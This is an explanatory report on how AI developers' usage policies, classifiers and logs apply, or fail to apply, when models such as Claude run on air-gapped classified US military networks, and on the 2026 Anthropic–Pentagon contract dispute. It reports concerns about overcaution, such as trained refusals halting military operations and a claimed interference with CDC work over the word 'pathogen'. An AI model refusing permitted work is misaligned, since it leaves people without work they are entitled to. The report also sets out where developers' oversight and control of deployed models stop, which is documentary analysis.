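# What AI developers can see and enforce when their models run on classified US networks

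## How a commercial AI model reaches a classified network

Companies that develop large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, set usage policies that govern what customers may do with the models. A contract or terms of service make these policies binding. Anthropic, which develops the model Claude, has refused to drop two prohibitions for the US military. Customers may not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human supervision. Developers call such prohibitions red lines. From late 2024, Claude was available to the US Department of Defense (the Department) on systems that hold secret information and have no connection to the public internet.

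On 3 January 2026 US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that they used Claude during the operation, through the defence contractor Palantir. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that an Anthropic executive then asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Anthropic's technology. The question alarmed officials at the Department, though Anthropic disputes that it meant to signal disapproval of any particular operation. If the forces had used Anthropic's public service, the company could have started with its own records. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren had involved his company's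 tools, and he said that he did not know.

What a developer can find out about how its model is used on a classified network, and what it can prevent, depends largely on whose computers the model runs on and who put it there.

### Enforcement on an ordinary commercial service

When a customer uses a model through the developer's website or API (application programming interface, which lets other software call the model), the model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so every request passes through those computers.

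A request arrives with an account's credentials, so the developer knows which customer sent it. A classifier, a separate program that flags or blocks prohibited text, can stop the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, because its training included examples of requests to turn down. Another classifier can check the answer and cut it off. The developer also keeps a log of requests and answers, usually for a limited time.

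When flags accumulate on an account, or a tip arrives from outside, an employee reads the exchanges. A single request is often ambiguous. A request to find which phone numbers in a list called each other most often could come from a billing analyst or from someone mapping a protest movement, and only the rest of the account's traffic might show which. If the employee finds a breach, the developer can warn the customer, restrict the account or close it. Closure takes effect immediately because the customer's next request has to go to the same servers.

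Afterwards the developer can add a classifier, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation) or retrain the model. Customers all use copies that the developer runs, so it can deploy a fix for everyone without any of them installing anything.

None of this needs the customer's cooperation, but it does require access to the traffic. Developers lose some of that access even in ordinary commercial use, though classified use is the most extreme case. Some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer stores none of their requests. Others rent the model through a cloud company such as Amazon, whose servers then carry the requests.

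### Networks, Impact Levels and the air gap

The Department runs separate networks for information of different sensitivity. NIPRNet (the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network) carries unclassified work and connects to the internet. SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network) carries classified information, and JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System) carries top-secret material. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes both classified networks as air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks and data enters or leaves only through a deliberate, approved transfer.

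WIRED reported on 29 October 2026 that a contractor from the consultancy Accenture had connected a personal account of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to a NIPRNet environment used by several intelligence agencies, and that the tool ran there for about two months. Accenture said that an independent investigation had found the allegations to be without merit. Such a connection is possible only because NIPRNet reaches the internet. A personal Claude Code account sends its requests to Anthropic's servers, which cannot be reached from SIPRNet or JWICS. Using Claude on those networks requires installing a copy of the model inside them.

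Most of these copies run in a cloud, that is, in data centres whose operator rents out computing power. The Department grades clouds by Impact Level (IL), and the grades come up in nearly every announcement about military AI. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the security rules for the Department's clouds, lists four in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025):

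- IL2 is for unclassified information that needs no special control.
- IL4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government restricts.
- IL5 is for controlled unclassified information too, and also for unclassified national-security systems.
- IL6 is for classified information up to secret.

Levels 1 and 3 are missing because DISA merged them into neighbouring levels and kept the old numbers for the rest, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* explains. DISA's guide pairs IL4 and IL5 with NIPRNet and IL6 with SIPRNet. It covers work only up to the secret level, and other policies apply above that. "IL7", which appears in the Department's press releases, is a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

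The most important step for a developer is the move from IL5 to IL6. A model at IL5 handles sensitive work but not classified information. At IL6, the security assessor Coalfire notes in *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, every physical site must provide dedicated infrastructure for classified information. Such a cloud joins SIPRNet through an access point, which the defence software vendor Second Front defines in its glossary as a secure gateway between a military network and a cloud. Soldiers can reach the model through this gateway, but it doesn't give the developer a connection back to its own offices.

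### Approval and transfer

Before a model goes onto any of these networks, officials have to approve the system it runs in. Under DISA's guide, a cloud provider needs a provisional authorization from the Department to host military work. An authorizing official, the person in a military service or agency who accepts the security risk, can then grant an authority to operate. Approval brings continuing duties under the guide, which has rules on monitoring, changes to an approved service, background investigations of the provider's staff, and the provider's use of the Department's data.

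This can be slow even on an unclassified network. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for the Department's unclassified portal on 9 February 2026. Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, reported that in June the company expected it to go live in early July. It went live on 31 August. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, says this followed months of security testing. How much of the wait was testing and how much was negotiation is not public.

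An air-gapped network requires a further step, in which staff transfer the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produced, and the software that runs them. In outline, cleared staff bring the files to a transfer point on approved storage media or through a one-way data device. Scanning tools and reviewers check the files, and an administrator on the classified side installs them. The review has limits. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker quoted by IBTimes UK, warned that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and differently after being moved to a classified one without adequate review.

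A new version of the model or of a classifier therefore reaches the classified network only when someone transfers it there, so a fix that takes hours on the public service has to wait for the next approved transfer. Records of what users asked need a security review before they leave the network, because the requests may contain secrets. How far the developer's cleared employees, or tools inside the network, can make up for these limits varies between arrangements and is disputed.

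### The parties and their contracts

Four parties are involved. The developer trains the model, and the cloud provider owns the computers it runs on. An integrator, such as Palantir, builds the model into a larger system that it supplies to the government. The user is an analyst, planner or officer in an agency or command. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, develops a model and runs a cloud.

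Claude first reached classified work through an integrator. Scientific American reports that in late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a Palantir platform with a security level up to secret, and that by public accounts it was the first large language model inside classified systems. The Department buys from Palantir, and Palantir deals with Anthropic. One of the products involved is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence and operations. An officer can use Maven without opening an account with Anthropic, which is why an Anthropic executive with a question about the Maduro raid asked Palantir.

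The Department next contracted with AI developers directly. On 14 July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a multi-step task with some independence. The Department may spend up to 200 million dollars under each award, though actual spending may be lower. After a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it redacted. The four companies had agreed to build prototypes, brief officials on their models' current and likely future capabilities, and join tabletop exercises. In return, the Department could give them test data and briefings on missions and threats.

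Putting the four companies' models on classified networks under these awards required amendments, and Anthropic refused to sign one that lacked its two prohibitions. Until then, Anthropic had been both a supplier to Palantir, with Claude already in classified use, and a direct contractor negotiating a further deployment. OpenAI signed an amendment, and its amended contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help government staff use the system.

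Agencies can also get models less directly. CDAO's announcement mentions an Army workspace that runs on a product called Ask Sage and gives commands and headquarters staff access to many models. It also lists models embedded in the Department's own data platforms. Civilian agencies can buy through resellers or cloud companies.

Each company in the chain can also add its own controls, so when a model in an integrator's product declines a request, the cause may be the developer's training or another company's filter. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* describes a December 2025 White House memorandum on government purchases of language models. Under the memorandum, a vendor that did not develop the model may have to disclose the classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and filters it has added. The memorandum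 does not bind national-security systems, but it encourages agencies to apply it to them where they can.

### The government versions

Anthropic has two products with confusingly similar names. Claude Gov, announced in June 2025, is a separate set of models for national-security customers in classified environments. Anthropic said these models refuse requests involving classified material less often than the public Claude does. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) describes Claude for Government as a service for sensitive unclassified work, hosted on clouds that have passed the civilian government's security programme. Federal civilian agencies kept buying it during the dispute with the Department. On 27 October 2026 the government's central purchasing agency agreed a 40 per cent discount with Anthropic. The company says about 500 federal, state and local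 organisations use Claude, but Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* notes that nobody has independently verified the figure.

OpenAI sells to agencies through OpenAI for Government, which it launched in the summer of 2025. ChatGPT Mil, the military version of its chatbot, is part of OpenAI for Government, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. ChatGPT Mil holds an IL5 accreditation. According to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), it runs on authorised government cloud infrastructure, the data stay in the government environment, and OpenAI does not use them to train its public or commercial models. The company also wrote that the models have safeguards "supporting all lawful uses". The phrase echoes the standard the Department asks of its suppliers, which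 lets it use a model for anything the law allows.

It is less clear how those safeguards compare with the public product's. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Department's unclassified systems. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can remove some safeguards and keep others, but neither account lists which ones were removed. One of Axios' sources thought the change hardly mattered for unclassified work, where people mostly want help with slides.

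Google's cloud division supplies Gemini for Government, and the Department's version has IL5 clearance. Starshield AI supplies xAI's Grok model to the Department as Grok for Government. It is also at IL5 and offers a choice of reasoning modes, persistent projects and reusable "playbooks" for repeated tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. The public descriptions of both products mostly cover features, with very little about what the models will decline to do.

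Microsoft and Amazon mainly provide infrastructure. Both sell other companies' models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, through their clouds, and both run separate clouds for government customers. An agency that gets a model this way contracts with the cloud company, and the developer is the cloud company's supplier.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. Reflection, a start-up that DW describes as a maker of open-source AI, is among the Department's suppliers for classified networks. Once the Department has installed an open-weight model, it can keep running it without the developer's servers, and the developer can't cut off access by closing an account.

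### GenAI.mil

Most of the Department's staff use these products through GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with only Gemini, and officials said then that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026. Claude never joined, because of the dispute over Anthropic's prohibitions (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

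By the end of August 2026, the portal had drawn 1.7 million of its more than three million eligible users, according to ExecutiveGov. A January 2026 memorandum required Navy and Marine Corps organisations to move to it by 30 April, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). Navy guidance allows controlled unclassified information on the portal, but not personally identifiable or protected health information.

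Accounts differ on what GenAI.mil can do. The War Department, as the Trump administration has called the Department of Defense since September 2025, claimed in its May 2026 announcement that personnel had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on the portal in five months. But in September an official told a reporter anonymously that they had no API access and no way to build agents, and that work that took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account took about four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The two may have meant different things by "agent" or had different levels of access. GenAI.mil is an IL5 system, so a model's presence on it is not evidence that the model is available for secret work.

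### Availability on classified networks

In February 2026 Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, through Palantir, according to Axios. OpenAI's amendment followed at the end of the month. In March the Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national-security systems, and it lets the Department exclude the supplier from contracts. Anthropic went to court. On 1 May the Department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI at IL6 and IL7 "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

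Models reach users some time after the agreements are signed. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were already on contract while others were still finalising details, and the Department gave no dates for when users would get the models. At least two models were available by September. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Claude. He said Maven had moved months earlier and its users now had newer versions of ChatGPT as well as Grok. He also said they liked ChatGPT "a lot better", but he was defending the change.

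The Department has since stated that it no longer uses Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* (2026). In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, was using Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos despite the ban. In November, the government asked the appeals court to reject Anthropic's request for a rehearing of its case, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

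| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Anthropic makes Claude available on a Palantir platform for information up to secret | Scientific American |
| 14 July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI receive awards with a ceiling of 200 million dollars each | CDAO |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens for unclassified work, with Gemini | Vincent |
| 3 January 2026 | US forces capture Maduro, reportedly with the use of Claude | Scientific American |
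| 9 February 2026 | OpenAI announces a custom ChatGPT for GenAI.mil | OpenAI |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI's amended contract extends to classified networks | The Intercept |
| March 2026 | The Department designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Business Today |
| 1 May 2026 | The Department announces eight suppliers for IL6 and IL7 | Breaking Defense |
| 27 August 2026 | A federal judge in California rules for Anthropic on the wider federal restrictions | MeriTalk |
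| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government join GenAI.mil | Vincent |
| 10 September 2026 | Michael puts the move of classified work off Claude at about 90 per cent | Vincent |
| 25 September 2026 | The appeals court in Washington upholds the Department's designation, 2–1 | MeriTalk |
| 13 October 2026 | Anthropic asks for a rehearing | Business Today |
| 27 October 2026 | Anthropic and the civilian purchasing agency extend their Claude agreement | Business Today |
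| 18 November 2026 | The government opposes a rehearing by the full appeals court | Foretek |

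## The Department's view: any lawful use, with no supplier's veto

The Department wants to use the models it buys for anything the law allows, and it does not want their developers to have a say in particular uses. Officials have called this standard "all lawful purposes", "any lawful use" and "lawful operational use". Its main advocate is Emil Michael, the under secretary who took over the Department's AI work in August 2025 and led the negotiations with Anthropic.

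### Who makes the rules

Michael's central argument is that rules for the military should come from the democratic process, not from companies. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’*, he described how limits on surveillance are set: Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and the Department complies. He argued that a company that adds its own prohibitions is making policy that nobody voted for, which he called "not democratic."

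He told DefenseScoop that the Department wanted models to have guardrails, but tuned to military work and no stricter than the law. In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* he said the military would treat AI like any other technology, and that if it used a model unlawfully, "that's on us". On this view Anthropic is like a jet engine maker, which doesn't approve the flights. The comparison is imperfect because the possible uses of AI in war keep changing, unlike those of an engine, as The Washington Post noted in a report republished as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*.

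Some people who distrust the Department share Michael's premise. One is Heidy Khlaaf, a critic of military AI and former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute. She told The Intercept for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that private corporations should not make decisions in warfare that are the obligations of states, including decisions about the guardrails that constrain a military's use of a model.

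The Department's argument against a supplier's veto is weaker when it has other suppliers, because a company that won't sell its product for some purpose isn't setting a rule for the military if the military can buy from someone else. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in The Washington Post's report that the solution was to cancel the contract. But in February 2026 Claude was the only model on the Department's classified networks, so for a while Anthropic's terms worked much like a rule. Michael said this was why he wanted several suppliers on identical terms.

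### Exceptions and refusals

Michael also argues, most fully in an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), that negotiating exceptions to a supplier's restrictions is impractical. He said that the contract the Biden administration had signed with Anthropic contained 25 pages of things the Department could not do, including planning a kinetic strike (an attack with physical force, such as missiles or bombs). He then spent three months negotiating with Anthropic, much of it scenario by scenario. In one scenario, hundreds of drones descend on a sleeping base and only an AI-guided laser is quick enough to stop them. Anthropic granted an exception. In another, the military has 90 seconds to stop a barrage of hypersonic missiles. By Michael's account, Anthropic said that this might be an exception too, but that he should call each time he needed one. He objected that he could not foresee every exception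 for a department of three million people.

Anthropic calls the phone call story "patently false" and says it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. The published versions also differ on the date and the type of missile. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dated the conversation to early December and described hypersonic missiles. A defence official told The Washington Post about a meeting in January and a nuclear-armed intercontinental ballistic missile. Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his version.

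The Department also has a practical argument, which does not depend on that conversation. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* quotes a senior official as saying that there was a large grey area around both of Anthropic's prohibitions, and that the Department could not negotiate individual cases. For example, a person might switch on a base's defences and leave software to choose which of 100 incoming drones to hit first. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is a fully autonomous weapon, and a commander can't wait for the supplier's opinion.

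Officials also don't want to argue about cases afterwards, Axios reported. To judge a finished operation, a supplier would have to learn what happened in it, which may be secret. Michael said that Anthropic's inquiry to Palantir about the Maduro raid was an attempt to get classified information. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought this reaction was excessive. She told DefenseScoop that asking how a customer uses a new and unpredictable technology is different from insisting that the customer follow the supplier's rules. She seems right that the two can be separated, and a contract could in principle give a supplier information without giving it a veto.

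Michael worried most that the model would fail during an operation. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, quotes his reaction to the inquiry about the raid: "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". He feared that such a failure would put troops at risk in the next such fight, and he raised the concern with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

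This worry covers two possibilities. Anthropic might withdraw or alter Claude because it disapproved of an operation, or Claude might refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. Anthropic has since told an appeals court that it can't manipulate Claude once the model is on a classified network, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. That statement doesn't address trained refusals, which are part of the model's weights and remain wherever the model is deployed. The Internet Governance Project thinks Anthropic was justified in resisting the Department but still considers the worry about refusals legitimate. It gives a civilian example, claiming that Claude's restrictions on the word "pathogen" interfered with work at the Centers for Disease Control.

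It is unclear how often this happens in military work. In these interviews, Michael described what might go wrong but gave no case in which a refusal had harmed an operation. Dario Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic had no evidence that the military had ever run into either of the company's two prohibitions.

An "any lawful use" clause changes what the customer may ask for, but it would not remove trained refusals, which the developer would have to change in the model. The Department appears to have sought that change as well. Through its lawsuit for the contract papers, The Intercept received a version of OpenAI's agreement that called for models with "minimal refusal rates" in national-security work. OpenAI says that the Department proposed this wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document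 was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. A Department spokesman said the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

### Rules that already bind the military

If suppliers drop their limits, only the law and the Department's own policies remain, and officials say these are enough. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order before the government wiretaps someone in the United States to gather foreign intelligence. DoD Directive 3000.09, the Department's main policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department also told The Washington Post that its policy keeps a human in the loop on every decision to use nuclear weapons. Michael concluded that existing rules bar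 what Anthropic fears, so a ban in the contract is unnecessary.

For autonomous weapons, this reply rests mostly on a directive that the Department wrote and can rewrite. No statute prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to Hegseth (Warren, 2026). The directive also lets officials decide what level of human judgment is "appropriate". Michael says he wants more autonomy in some systems. His usual example is Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield with some interceptors in orbit, where no human could identify a target and fire in the time available. According to The Republic, he said that the military was working out procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, and that he considered this case low-risk because the target is an incoming weapon in space. The example is reasonable, but Anthropic says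 missile defence was not in dispute.

For surveillance, the gap is data the government can buy. Brokers sell records of people's locations and web browsing, and the Internet Governance Project notes that agencies may lawfully acquire these records in bulk and analyse them with AI. In the past, there was too much of this data, in too many pieces, to be of much use. Anthropic asked for a clause against bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Department refused. Michael told Pirate Wires that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet, and asked why the Department should not do the same. He added that mass surveillance was "not our business", since the military is not the FBI.

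He has a point about the double standard, though a company that scrapes the web to train a model doesn't have a government's power over the people in the data. More importantly, his reply shows that Anthropic and the Department disagreed here about legal conduct. Citing existing law can't settle that disagreement, because Anthropic's complaint is that the law is outdated.

### From memorandum to ultimatum

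The Department made the standard a procurement policy on 9 January 2026, six days after the Maduro raid. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists three memoranda of that date. In one of them, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Department buys AI services. It is unclear whether every such contract had the language by then.

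In the same memorandum, Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. The Department would therefore depend on its suppliers' continued cooperation even while it rejected their usage policies. Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that don't come from statute. The memorandum doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, so it is unclear whether the board could waive any of it. But the directive is not a statute, which makes it a weaker guarantee than Michael suggested. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how far a model behaves as people intend.

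By mid-February the Department was pressing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes" in both classified and unclassified work. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and demanded that Anthropic remove its restrictions by 5:01 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, it could lose its contract and the Department could designate it a supply-chain risk. Officials also raised the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put national-defence orders first.

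These threats are hard to reconcile, because a designation would exclude Anthropic from military work while the Defense Production Act would compel it to keep supplying the military. Michael hinted at the reasoning when he told CBS News that no company would remove software the Department was using until the Department had an alternative. Compulsion could have kept Anthropic's software available until then. The Washington Post reported that experts were split on whether the act could apply at all. Katie Sweeten, a former Justice Department liaison to the Pentagon, said that using the act this way should worry every AI company.

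The Department also offered concessions. Michael said on 26 February that it would acknowledge in writing the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and its own policies on autonomous weapons, though acknowledging existing rules adds little to them. The Department had also invited Anthropic to take part in its AI ethics board. But Michael would not write the two prohibitions into the contract. He said the Department would never promise a company in writing to give up the ability to defend itself. Anthropic replied that the new wording came with legal language that would let the Department disregard the safeguards at will.

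Sean Parnell, the Department's chief spokesman, wrote the same day that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. He called the demand "a simple, common-sense request" that would keep Anthropic from endangering operations. The Department still would not promise to refrain from either use. It argues that a promise would give a supplier grounds to object later, in circumstances that neither side can foresee. This argument is coherent, and it applies even if officials mean what they say about surveillance.

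Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Department six months to phase them out, and Hegseth moved to designate the company.

### What the other suppliers accepted

xAI appears to have agreed first. In February a source told Axios that it had accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification, and officials told The Washington Post that it had signed a deal for classified systems. The company did not comment to either, and the wording of its classified agreement is not public. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained include a section on "System Oversight", entirely redacted, in OpenAI's amendment of 27 February. The papers released for xAI and Google contain no such section. That is weak evidence of a difference, because when The Intercept published its report in September the government had not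 yet produced those companies' contracts for classified networks.

More is known about Google's agreement, though nearly all of it comes from an anonymous source. The Information, a technology news site, reported in late April that Google had agreed to let the Department use its models for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters could not verify the report. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a source who separately confirmed the "all lawful use" standard, and Google's public-sector division said the arrangement amended an existing contract. The full contract is classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

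TradingPedia's *Google reportedly secures classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026) gives the longest extracts from The Information's report. In one, the parties agree that the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that it "should not be used" for them "without appropriate human oversight and control". In another, they agree that the contract "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

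If the extracts are accurate, Google accepted the Department's position almost completely. "Should not be used" is weaker than "may not be used", and "appropriate" is a vague term that also appears in Directive 3000.09. The duty to adjust filters may matter most, because filters and trained refusals are among the few limits that a developer can send into an air-gapped network with its model. Google has reportedly agreed to help change them on request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal, saying that Google "can't veto usage".

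Google did keep some choice over what it builds. Tom's Hardware reports that Google withdrew in February from a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. A company can decline a project and still have no say over how the military uses a general-purpose model it has already supplied.

The Department announced its wider set of agreements on 1 May, naming seven companies in the morning and adding Oracle a few hours later. The Department of War's official statement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gave no contract terms. OpenAI said the announcement referred to its existing agreement, and Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) noted that Amazon and Microsoft had long worked on classified systems. Reflection had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals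 with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

The terms probably differ between companies. Michael said in March that he wanted to give every laboratory "the same exact terms", but on the day of the announcement he told CNBC that guardrails were negotiable with each company, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). A source told the newspaper that Nvidia's agreement covers its open Nemotron models and includes language about civil liberties, constitutional rights and applicable law. Another anonymous source, quoted by Newsmax, said an unnamed company's agreement has similar language and also calls for human oversight of missions in which an AI system acts autonomously or semi-autonomously.

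It is puzzling that the Department accepted these clauses, because they resemble what Anthropic wanted. They probably restate duties the Department already recognises and leave it to decide whether it has met them. The Department had offered Anthropic similar terms in February. This explanation is a guess based on second-hand descriptions, and the full texts could show that some suppliers got stronger terms.

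### Who decides what is lawful

The main objection to the standard is that the Department judges its own compliance. Its own lawyers advise on whether a planned use is lawful, and on a classified network the facts are secret and the advice may be too. Hundreds of Google employees raised a version of this objection in April, when they asked their chief executive to refuse classified work. They wrote that harmful uses could occur without their ever knowing. Warren argues that the standard "leaves the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians, partly because the Department already buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data.

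Michael says that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing", and that the military is responsible if it breaks the law. That argument seems weak by itself, but a supplier's veto has a similar weakness because the supplier's lawyers are not independent either. They answer to a company with commercial interests, and they usually know less about an operation than the officers who planned it. The Department would say that if the law is too permissive, Congress should change it, and the change would apply to every supplier's model, not only Anthropic's.

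This is a good answer as long as Congress can find out what the Department is doing. Warren wrote on 6 July that, despite earlier congressional requests, the Department had provided no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, any changes proposed during negotiations, and an explanation of how xAI's February terms differed from the rest. She also asked whether the Department had offered any of the eight companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic. She set a deadline of 20 July, but the Department is not obliged to answer a letter from a single senator.

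## Anthropic's view: named prohibitions written into the contract

Anthropic accepts much of the Department's position on who is in charge. On 26 February 2026, the day before Hegseth's deadline, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he listed operational planning and cyber operations among the military's existing uses of Claude. But he wanted the contract to forbid mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons by name, even where the law allows them.

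### The case against each use

Amodei argues that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. His main example is the data about Americans that agencies can already buy without a warrant. He notes that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy concerns this raises, and that members of both parties in Congress have opposed the practice. A capable model can combine scattered records that each show little into a detailed picture of any person's life, on a massive scale.

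Where buying and combining the records is legal, the contract has to name the practice to prohibit it. Anthropic can agree with the Department that changing the law is up to Congress and still decline to help with the practice in the meantime.

Amodei objects to using today's models in fully autonomous weapons because they "are simply not reliable enough" to select and engage targets with no human involved. Anthropic offered to work with the Department on research to improve their reliability, but by his account the Department did not accept. He doesn't oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He calls partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and he accepts that fully autonomous ones may prove critical too.

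He had been making these arguments to Michael since December, in emails that became public through Anthropic's lawsuits. His position stayed consistent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he wrote on 15 January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the Department conducts operations. He also saw a reliability problem in surveillance, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

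The reliability argument supports a ban today, because a developer usually knows its own model's failures best, but it is a weaker basis for a ban with no end date. Amodei's statement gives no test results and no standard a model would have to meet before Anthropic lifted the ban, so it is unclear who would decide that a model was ready. The Department also tests each Claude model before approving it for use, and may think it can judge readiness itself.

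The ban on fully autonomous weapons is also narrower than it sounds, because Amodei defines them as weapons that take humans out of the loop "entirely". A weapon falls outside that definition if a model picks the targets and an officer approves each one after a few seconds' thought, although the model's mistakes could be just as deadly. The ban on surveillance is also limited. It protects only people in the United States, and Amodei supports using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence.

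### The Department's freedom to buy elsewhere

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, says that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its contract terms, and that Anthropic has never challenged this. In the emails, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move off Claude if it wanted a different supplier.

Anthropic's main reply to the charge that it is making rules for the military is that the dispute is a choice of supplier. Hegseth seems to have seen it that way too when he met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government has not disputed, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said the Department had many other vendors that had never raised them.

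But the Department could not replace Claude immediately. A senior official conceded to Axios that month that the other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Amodei promised to keep Claude available for as long as a transition required, but on the terms Anthropic had proposed, so both prohibitions would still apply while the Department looked for a replacement.

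### What the policy relaxes for government agencies

Anthropic's general Usage Policy applies to its ordinary customers. The company's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) introduced a version that took effect on 15 September 2025, and it published another in 2026. Anthropic writes exceptions to the policy into its contracts with some government agencies.

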